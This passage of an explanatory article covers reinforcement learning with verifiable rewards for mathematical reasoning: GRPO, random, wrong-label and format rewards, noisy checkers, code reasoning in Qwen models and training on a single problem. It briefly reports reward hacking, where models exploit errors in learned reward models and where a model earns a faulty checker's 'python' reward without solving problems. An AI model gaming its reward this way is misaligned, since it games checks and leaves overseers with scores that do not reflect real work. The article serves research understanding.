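# Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning with random, wrong, single-example or self-generated rewards

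## How does reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, most often mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the "dominant paradigm" for turning a pretrained language model into one that reasons at length.

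In 2025 several research groups reported that some models got better at mathematics even when the reward carried little or no information about which answers were right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards by coip flip, and one model still improved nearly three quarters as much on a standard test as it did when rewarded for correct answers. Other groups trained a model on a single problem, rewarded it for matching its own most frequent answer, or rewarded it only for its confidence. Researchers disagree about whether these results apply to reinforcement learning in general or only to a few models and a few tests. Following this disagreement requires some knowledge of how the training normally works.

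### From predicting text to solving problems

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that it better predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and often answers a question because an answer is the likely continuation. Many developers finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture rich in mathematics, code and worked tasks. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Math models heavily in this way. According to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it continued pretraining the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical web pages, books, code and exam questions, along with problems and solutions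 that earlier Qwen models had written.

Instruction tuning usually comes next. The model trains on requests paired with good responses, each pair wrapped in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues prepared about 2.5 million step-by-step solutions in English and Chinese. "Instruct" in a model's name means it has been instruction-tuned.

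Reinforcement learning has traditionally followed instruction tuning. In its older form, a separate neural network, the reward model, learned to imitate human preferences and then scored the language model's responses. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). They replaced the reward model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. A model with 8 billion parameters improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on a harder set of competition problems.

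A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a far larger effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with one reward for a correct answer and another for proper formatting. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult American competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks, because in long training runs a model tends to find and exploit their errors. The method seemed to work because answers were strictly checked against the truth, so later reports of success without such a check were surprising.

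### One training step

At the start of each training step, the current model generates a group of complete responses, called rollouts, for each problem. The rollouts differ because generation involves chance. *DeepSeek-R1* and Shao and colleagues both used 16 rollouts per problem.

A program then checks the model's final answer. The prompt asks for this answer in a fixed place, usually inside a box, so that the program can extract it and compare it with the known answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, which is called a ground-truth reward. Because the program doesn't check the reasoning, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct solution, and a correct solution can get 0 if its answer is outside the box. In *Tulu 3*, a more forgiving rule for locating the answer sometimes raised the same model's measured score by as much as 10 points.

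The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse each rollout did than its siblings. Nearly all the experiments on unusual rewards use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the average reward of the group as the expectation. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

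$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model produces 8 rollouts and 2 of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. If 6 of the 8 had been correct, each correct rollout would have an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Rollouts with the rarer outcome therefore get the stronger push, upward if they are correct and downward if they are wrong.

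Every token in a rollout receives the advantage of the whole rollout. If a solution includes some confused steps but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces those steps along with the rest.

Now suppose that all 8 rollouts are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which would make each advantage 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as in the formula in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), so each advantage is exactly zero. The same happens when all 8 rollouts are correct. A group with uniform scores therefore contributes nothing to the model's update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

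Developers choose problems that the model solves only some of the time. For the reinforcement learning stage of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, Yang and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each problem and kept only the problems with 2 to 5 correct responses. They judged that the model couldn't learn from problems with fewer correct responses and had little left to learn from those with more.

By the same arithmetic, a coin-flip reward differs from no reward. If a fair coin flip sets the reward for each of eight answers, all eight rewards match in only 1 group out of 128 on average. Almost every group therefore has nonzero advantages, although they have nothing to do with mathematics.

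### The objective and the clipping rule

With the advantages in hand, the algorithm adjusts the parameters so as to increase a quantity called the objective. In *DeepSeekMath* it is an average over the rollouts of each group, and the contribution of each rollout, S_i, is in turn an average over its tokens:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(C_{i,t}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

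$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the model with those parameters, considered as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning calls such a rule a policy.
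- 𝔼 is an average over problems q and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- o_i is the i-th of the G rollouts, |o_i| is its length in tokens, o_{i,t} is its t-th token, and o_{i,<t} is everything in the rollout before that token.
- C_{i,t} is what the t-th token of rollout i contributes, after clipping and before the deduction weighted by β.
- π_old is the model as it stood when it generated the rollouts.
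- ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio: the token's probability under the current parameters, divided by its probability when the model sampled it.
- A_i is the advantage, and ε sets how far the ratio may move before clipping takes effect.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the model with a fixed reference copy, π_ref, and the weight β sets how strongly the objective discourages drifting away from that copy.

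At the start of an update, the current model and the old one are identical, so every ratio equals 1. A positive advantage then raises the token's probability, and a negative advantage lowers it. Because the probabilities of possible next tokens must sum to 1, lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others.

The ratio moves away from 1 because developers generally make more than one update from each batch of rollouts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, the system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, with one update for each. By the last update, the model had already changed, so the rollouts were slightly out of date. Clipping limits how far the algorithm relies on them. The function clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) returns ρ when ρ lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit otherwise.

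If ε is 0.2 and the model sampled a token with probability 0.10 in a rollout with a positive advantage, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point, the clipped term is the smaller of the two and is constant, so raising the probability further doesn't improve the objective. In a rollout with a negative advantage, lowering the probability likewise stops improving the objective at 0.08. Clipping never blocks a move back toward the old probability. It also has no effect when each batch of rollouts is used for only one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the ratio is still 1.

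DeepSeek found that a low ε cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while a high ε risked instability. In one stage of training it used an ε as high as 10, which for most purposes means hardly any clipping. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards partly to clipping, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

Published versions of GRPO differ. Chen and colleagues leave out the division by the length of the rollout. Shao and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the pull toward the reference copy, partly to make the effect of the rewards easier to isolate. As a result, a group with identical rewards produces no update in their set-up.

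### Entropy, sharpening and pass@k

Reinforcement learning can change a model in ways that a single accuracy figure does not reveal. One is a change in how widely the model spreads its probability. Policy entropy measures this:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt x. If a model divides its probability equally between two responses, the entropy is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gives one of them 90%, the entropy falls to about 0.33, and if it always gives the same response the entropy is zero. Low entropy means confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong.

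Sharpening means moving probability toward outputs the model already produces often. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem in 40% of its rollouts and spreads the other 60% over many other answers. If training raises the 40% to 90%, the model has become much more consistent, but it gives no answer that it couldn't give before. This looks like a large improvement if 12 is correct, but it makes the model worse if 12 is wrong.

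Researchers separate these possibilities by sampling several answers to each problem. The usual accuracy figure, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model gets right in one attempt, often averaged over several attempts to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 0.25 chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of 8 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. Sharpening can therefore raise pass@1 considerably while leaving pass@k unchanged or even lowering it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's pass@16 before training as a plausible ceiling on what the model could achieve by using its existing abilities better.

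Majority voting also draws many samples, but it returns only the most frequent answer. In the example above, with 12 correct, it would nearly always succeed, although a single attempt succeeds only 40% of the time. Majority voting raised the score of the trained model in *DeepSeek-R1* from 77.9% to 86.7%. Unlike pass@k, it needs no answer key, so it can be used to compute a reward even when the right answer is unknown.

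### The tests and the models

Four sets of problems recur in this literature. MATH-500 has 500 problems from a larger collection called MATH, in subjects such as algebra and number theory. AMC has 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for secondary-school students. One problem counts for 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 points on AIME, so a gain of 10 points on AIME corresponds to three problems. Shao and colleagues average 8 attempts at each AMC and AIME problem, which reduces the effect of chance in sampling but does not make 30 problems more representative. Wu and colleagues argue that the older problems had leaked into some models' training data.

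The experiments use models from a few families. Qwen2.5 is Alibaba's general-purpose series, and Qwen2.5-Math is its version for mathematics, with 1.5, 7 or 72 billion parameters. Llama 3 comes from Meta, and most of the experiments use its versions with 3 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has the advantage that its training data is public. The models' accuracy before reinforcement learning varies widely. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 36.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 9.0% for OLMo 2 7B.

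These are all small open models from 2024, much less capable than current systems. Researchers study them because anyone can download their weights, train them further and inspect the changes. One training run in *Spurious Rewards* took about a day on 8 graphics processors, so a university group could run similar experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became the usual choice, and many conclusions about reinforcement learning rest mainly on that model and its close relatives.

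### From true answers to false ones

The experiments keep most of this setup and change the source of the reward, though some confidence-based methods drop the reward and optimize entropy directly. The table below orders the signals by how much information they carry about the right answer. For the majority vote, Shao and colleagues took 64 samples from the untrained model and used the most frequent answer as the label, right or wrong. They made their wrong labels from the same votes, keeping only the problems where the majority was wrong, so each wrong label was an answer the model was fairly likely to give anyway. Wrong labels rank below the coin flip because a coin flip assigns rewards regardless of correctness, while a wrong label never rewards a correct answer.

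| Training signal | What training favours | Information about the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth for thousands of problems | An answer that matches the known one | Complete, for every training problem |
| Ground truth for one problem | An answer that matches the known one, on a single problem used over and over | Complete for that problem, none for any other |
| Majority vote | An answer that matches the model's own most frequent answer | Indirect: only as reliable as the model's favourite answers |
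| Confidence | Low entropy, or another measure of the model's certainty | Indirect: useful only where certainty and correctness go together |
| Format | A response with something inside the answer box | None about the answer's value |
| Coin flip | Any response, with a fixed probability such as 50% | None |
| Wrong label | An answer that matches a false label | Negative: correct answers earn nothing |

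## What happens when the rewards are random, wrong or only about format?

Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Training with wrong labels raised it by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct labels. These gains are surprising because a reward unrelated to the answer should teach a model no mathematics, and a reward for wrong answers should make it worse.

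### What an unreliable reward should teach

The direction of learning should depend on the gap between how often correct answers earn a reward and how often incorrect answers do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers*, write this gap as

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate (the share of incorrect answers that the checker rewards) and ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let r̃ be the reward that the checker actually gives. Then the average reward is

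$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*]=\rho^{+}+J\,r^*$$

An incorrect answer gets an average reward of ρ⁺, and a correct answer gets ρ⁺ + J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels ρ⁺, so only J separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct. With a perfect checker, J is 1 and each correct answer's reward is 0.5 above the group's mean. If the checker misjudges 40% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, J is 0.2 and a correct answer's reward is on average only 0.1 above the mean, so training still favors correct answers, but a fifth as strongly.

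*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, works out what this implies for a whole training run. It treats the language model as a mixture of recurring correct and incorrect ways of reasoning that compete for probability. If J is positive, the correct ones gain probability at a rate proportional to J. If J is zero, probability drifts in no particular direction, and if J is negative, the incorrect ones take over. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation agreed with this, although false positives did more damage than false negatives. With J at 0.3, the score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

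The table applies the formula to the rewards in this literature.

| Reward | Share of correct answers that earn it | Share of incorrect answers that earn it | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Ground truth with 40% of rewards flipped | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Fair coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Wrong label | 0% | Those that match the label | Below 0 |
| Inverted ground truth | 0% | 100% | −1 |
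| Format (something inside the answer box) | About 100% | Those with a filled box | Above 0 until every response has a filled box |

The format reward has a positive J only because a response without a readable answer counts as incorrect. Before training, Shao and colleagues could extract an answer from 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500, and 49.4% of all responses were correct. So 29.5% of all responses followed the format but were incorrect. That is about 58% of the incorrect responses, which puts J at roughly 0.4. As the model learns to box its answer every time, J falls to zero and the model can learn nothing more from the format reward.

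The formula assumes that a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. This holds for coin-flip rewards but not for wrong labels, because the reward then depends on which incorrect answer the model gives, and a model can learn to give one incorrect answer more often than another. For wrong labels, a negative J therefore indicates a risk of collapse but doesn't firmly predict it.

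### Rewards that are partly wrong

The clearest support for the analysis comes from rewards that are right more often than wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward on a random share of them. On a flipped problem, every correct rollout earned 0 and every incorrect one earned 1. They used PPO instead of GRPO, with four rollouts per problem.

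With no flips, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 75.85%. With 40% of the problems flipped, it still peaked at 72.02%. Training failed at 50%, as the formula predicts, because J is then zero. This also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that the same general-purpose model improved clearly under all their rewards except the random one. Random rewards had their large effect in the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models instead.

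Lv and colleagues argue from their result that solutions with wrong answers must contain valuable reasoning, since otherwise rewarding so many of them would have done visible harm. But with a J of 0.2, the rewards still favour correct answers, so the model should improve even if the reasoning in its wrong solutions were worthless. The speed of training supports their argument better. Rad and colleagues' model implies that learning slows as J shrinks, but at the lower flip rates Lv and colleagues' training converged about as fast as it did without flips.

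The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Lv and colleagues' model began at about 5% on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model with a different prompt. More than half of the rise to 72% therefore only brought the model to a score it could reach without any training.

How well a model tolerates noise depends on the model and on how the errors are distributed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments with only 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues thought that flipping the rewards of individual rollouts, instead of whole problems, would hardly count as noise. But Plesner and colleagues, whose work with programming tests Gupta and Joshi review, found that individual flips did more harm. Flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping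 up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2 points.

Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that did not depend on the answer. They listed 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that" and "let me check", and gave 0.025 for each one that appeared, with a penalty for repetition. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Its accuracy then declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space before stating an answer. In one such response, the model had already found the right answer but kept reasoning.

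Lv and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the model had learned to reason during pretraining. But the reward depended on correctness more than it appears to, because they took the phrases from the outputs of a model they had trained with accurate rewards. The list therefore reflected some of what that training had selected.

Errors in the rewards did more harm outside mathematics. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help, using learned reward models of different accuracy as judges. A model trained with a judge that was right 85% of the time beat one trained with a 75% judge by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65% judge by a net 25%. The weakest judge's scores also clustered near the middle of the scale, and Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of that clustering from the effect of the judge's errors.

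### The comparison of rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

A reward with a positive J can therefore work even when it is often wrong. Shao and colleagues tested what happens when J is zero or lower. They trained on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems, and changed only the reward between runs. The system took 64 problems at a time, generated 16 rollouts for each, and split the resulting 1,024 rollouts into eight batches, with one update per batch. Training ran for 300 steps.

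The prompt already included an instruction to put the answer in a box, so the format reward partly trained the model to follow instructions. The wrong labels were the untrained model's most frequent answers on problems where those answers were wrong.

The table shows where each reward took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from its starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | MATH-500 after training | Gain in points | Share of the ground-truth gain |
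|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 93% |
| Ground truth for one problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 89% |
| Wrong labels | 73.5% | 24.1 | 83% |
| Coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | 47% |

A gain of 21.4 points is 107 more problems solved out of 500, far more than chance variation in the test could produce. Most of the improvement came within the first 50 training steps, though coin-flip rewards took longer to work. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they had little effect until after step 100, and the gain on AMC was only 4.9 points.

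The format reward oddly comes last, behind a reward that carries no information, but the order depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained for format scored 71.4% and the model trained on coin flips scored 65.0%. By the end of training, the format model's score had fallen and the coin-flip model had overtaken it. A single figure for each reward doesn't show this change, so small differences between the rewards in the table deserve little weight.

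Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that coin-flip rewards help because most of the responses they reward happen to be correct. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and because advantages sum to zero, the effects of rewarding and penalising correct responses should cancel out across many groups.

Changing the probability of a reward made little difference to the eventual gain. Shao and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 as well as 0.5, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each case, though at different speeds. At a probability of 0.001, all 16 rollouts receive no reward in about 98% of groups, and those groups produce no update. Only about one of the 64 groups in a batch then contributes to the update. Usually just one rollout in that group is rewarded, which gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each of the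 other 15 an advantage of −0.26. At a probability of zero, the model did not change, as expected.

Drift alone would sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it, so a consistent rise needs another cause. Shao and colleagues propose that the clipping rule in GRPO strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. The June 2025 version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision gives the bias from clipping as the main explanation.

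### A newer test and other models

Rewards other than ground truth helped much less on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the developers had finished training the models, than on AIME 2024. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with ground truth, 10.3 with the format reward and 10.2 with either wrong labels or coin flips. On AIME 2025, ground truth was still clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A change of 4.5 points is between one and two problems, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about 2 points may mean nothing.

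They suggest that the 2025 problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so a spurious reward has less existing knowledge to bring out. The same pattern would appear if the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. Either way, the newer test gives little evidence that spurious rewards improved the model's general mathematical ability.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on eight more models with the same data and settings. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, improved clearly with every reward but the random one, including the reward for wrong labels. OLMo 2 7B and its instruction-tuned version changed little with spurious rewards and improved substantially only with ground truth. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B improved with ground truth and with majority votes, which carry some information about correctness, but not with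 the format, random or wrong-label rewards. Models from the same family mostly behaved alike, which suggests that the results depended on what the models had learned in pretraining.

Models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning improved little with more of it. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models barely improved with any reward, even ground truth. A Llama model that had received the *Tulu 3* training still improved slightly on MATH-500 with ground-truth rewards.

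These results are a problem for research practice more than for any one method. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. If random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points, a 20-point gain on the same model is not enough to show that a new reward is useful. In their 2026 conference summary, Shao and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test several model families and run spurious rewards as controls.

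### How a wrong label can teach something useful

Gains from wrong labels are harder to explain than gains from coin-flip rewards, because wrong labels never reward a correct answer. Part of the explanation is that they penalise correct answers no more than any other response that fails to match the label. Wu and colleagues distinguish wrong labels from an inverted reward, which penalises only correct answers, giving them 0 and every incorrect response 1.

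Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts match the wrong label and are rewarded, 2 are correct, and the other 10 give a different wrong answer or none. Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other 12 about −0.58. A correct solution is therefore penalized no more than a rambling response that never reaches an answer. Shao and colleagues also used only problems that the model usually got wrong, so there are few correct solutions to suppress.

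They offer two reasons why the rewarded responses might be worth imitating. A response can match the label only if the grading program can extract its answer, so a wrong label works partly as a format reward. Many wrong answers are also close to the right one and come from largely sound reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly used repeated division with remainders to convert 999 to base six, but made a mistake and gave 4323 instead of 4343. A label of 4323 would reward both the correct method and the mistake.

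Format can't be the whole explanation, because training with the format reward alone ended about 10 points lower. Some of the "wrong" labels may also have been right. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and colleagues built a set of labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer. If a similar share of Shao and colleagues' labels were correct, this reward would carry a little information about which answers are right.

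Wrong labels still lowered accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Replacing 10% of the correct labels with the model's own wrong answers lowered it by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics tests, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Training on such labels also pushed pass@k below that of the untrained model for every k above 1, meaning the trained model solved fewer problems when given several attempts. Gupta and Joshi argue that random flips mostly slow learning, while errors that follow the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes. They use this difference to reconcile the studies that find noise harmless with those that find it destructive.

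### Code reasoning

Rewards assigned by coin flip don't favor good format or sound reasoning, so their effect must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that was common before training, became more common during it, and went along with correct answers. They found one they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then writes out the output it predicts, without being able to run the program. Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 contained Python code.

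For instance, one problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program for the distance formula and predicted the output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then worked out the exact form, 3√13. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model's pretraining data included many solutions of this kind.

Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it. Under most of the rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With coin-flip rewards it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards it rose at first, then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. After 150 steps of ground-truth training, 237 of the 500 responses contained code, compared with 325 at the start.

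To see where the gains came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the test problems by whether the model used code before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, problems where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7% in the 1.5B version. The share was higher when the reward was a coin flip. After 150 steps of that training, the 7B model solved 78 more problems than before, and problems where it had switched from words to code accounted for 64 of them.

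That figure counts every improvement on those problems as due to code, whatever the actual cause. Something besides the use of code also improved. If all 500 responses had used code and had been as accurate as the code responses were before training, the score would have been about 61%, or 11.5 points above the starting score. Training with coin-flip rewards eventually added 21.4 points. Accuracy also rose from 45.5% to 93.9% on the few problems that the coin-flip model answered in words both before and after training.

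### Forcing and forbidding code

A correlation between code and accuracy does not show which one causes the other, so Shao and colleagues manipulated the models' use of code. They first made each model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows the effect of this prompt alongside each model's earlier behavior.

| Model | Responses with code before | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | MATH-500 with usual prompt | MATH-500 with forced opening |
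|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | – | – | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | None | – | – | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | None | – | – | 36.8% | 15.2% |
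| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | None | – | – | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models, which are better with code than without it, improved by 15.0 and 24.2 points without any training, while most of the others got worse. This is roughly what one would expect if code caused the gains, but the forced sentence evidently did more than change how often the models wrote code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its responses, so failing every problem it had previously answered without code would have lowered its score by only about 5 points. Its score fell by 19. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that even meaningless placeholder text raised its score.

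Shao and colleagues next trained the models with a reward for any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code, and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt. Other models improved little. The Qwen2.5-Math result is weak evidence on its own, since those models improve under almost any reward, but the contrast with the other models strengthens it.

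Rewarding a habit that doesn't help can also greatly reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on simple arithmetic tasks, in which the checker mistakenly accepted responses containing "python". The model learned to earn the reward without solving the problem, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

In the most informative runs, which discouraged code, a response earned its usual reward only if it did not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that its earlier gain depended on code. Wrong labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on AMC and AIME, so their gains were largely independent of code. Ground truth also continued to help. The June 2025 paper reports no such run for coin flips, the case that most needs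 an explanation.

Discouraging code instead helped models that write it badly. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B got worse with the ordinary format and wrong-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when those rewards also discouraged code. Qwen2.5-7B benefited from abandoning code even without a penalty on it. Where training changed its approach, 93.9% of the improvement came from problems on which it switched from code to words. These results support the broader explanation that a reward helps when it moves a model toward whichever of its existing methods works best. That is often code for Qwen2.5-Math and ordinary language for Qwen2.5-7B.

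Training can also change habits other than how a model solves problems, such as repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, but their responses that contain code often don't. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response in which no string appeared more than ten times, and 0 to the rest. This improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC but did little or nothing for the other models they tested. Some of the apparent benefit of code may therefore come from reduced repetition.

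## Can a single training problem be enough?

Shao and colleagues made the reward unreliable but still trained on thousands of problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem and rewarded the model for matching the answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost as high as the 73.6% it reached after training on 1,209 problems. A single problem contains very little mathematics, so the training must have drawn mostly on what the model could already do. Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its solutions and state an answer, which is simpler than learning to reason better.

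### Choosing the problem

Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, the collection that Shao and colleagues also used, and first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all of them for 500 steps. They then scored each problem by how much the model's accuracy on it varied during that run:

$$v_i=\mathrm{var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E})$$

where s_{i,e} is the model's average accuracy on problem i during the e-th of E passes through the data. They expected problems with a high variance to be useful because reinforcement learning needs rewards that vary. This selection requires a full training run before the one-problem run can begin, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves no computation.

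The top-ranked problem concerns wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the wind speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. Writing P = kAV³, the first case gives k = 1/256. The second then gives V³ = 2048, so V is about 12.70. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

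The untrained model could already do nearly all of this. It usually got as far as the cube root. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% gave the answer as 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% gave 12.8.

The choice of problem mattered less than the selection method suggests. Wang and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Twelve of them, including the problem with the lowest variance, raised the model's best MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never produced the listed answer to those two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard.

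### Why one problem still provides a learning signal

To fill a training batch, Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times. The model wrote 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. Because the rollouts differ, some earn a reward and others don't. If 6.3% of rollouts give the answer 12.8, a group of 8 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. About 50 of the 128 groups therefore have nonzero advantages at the first step, so the model can learn from them.

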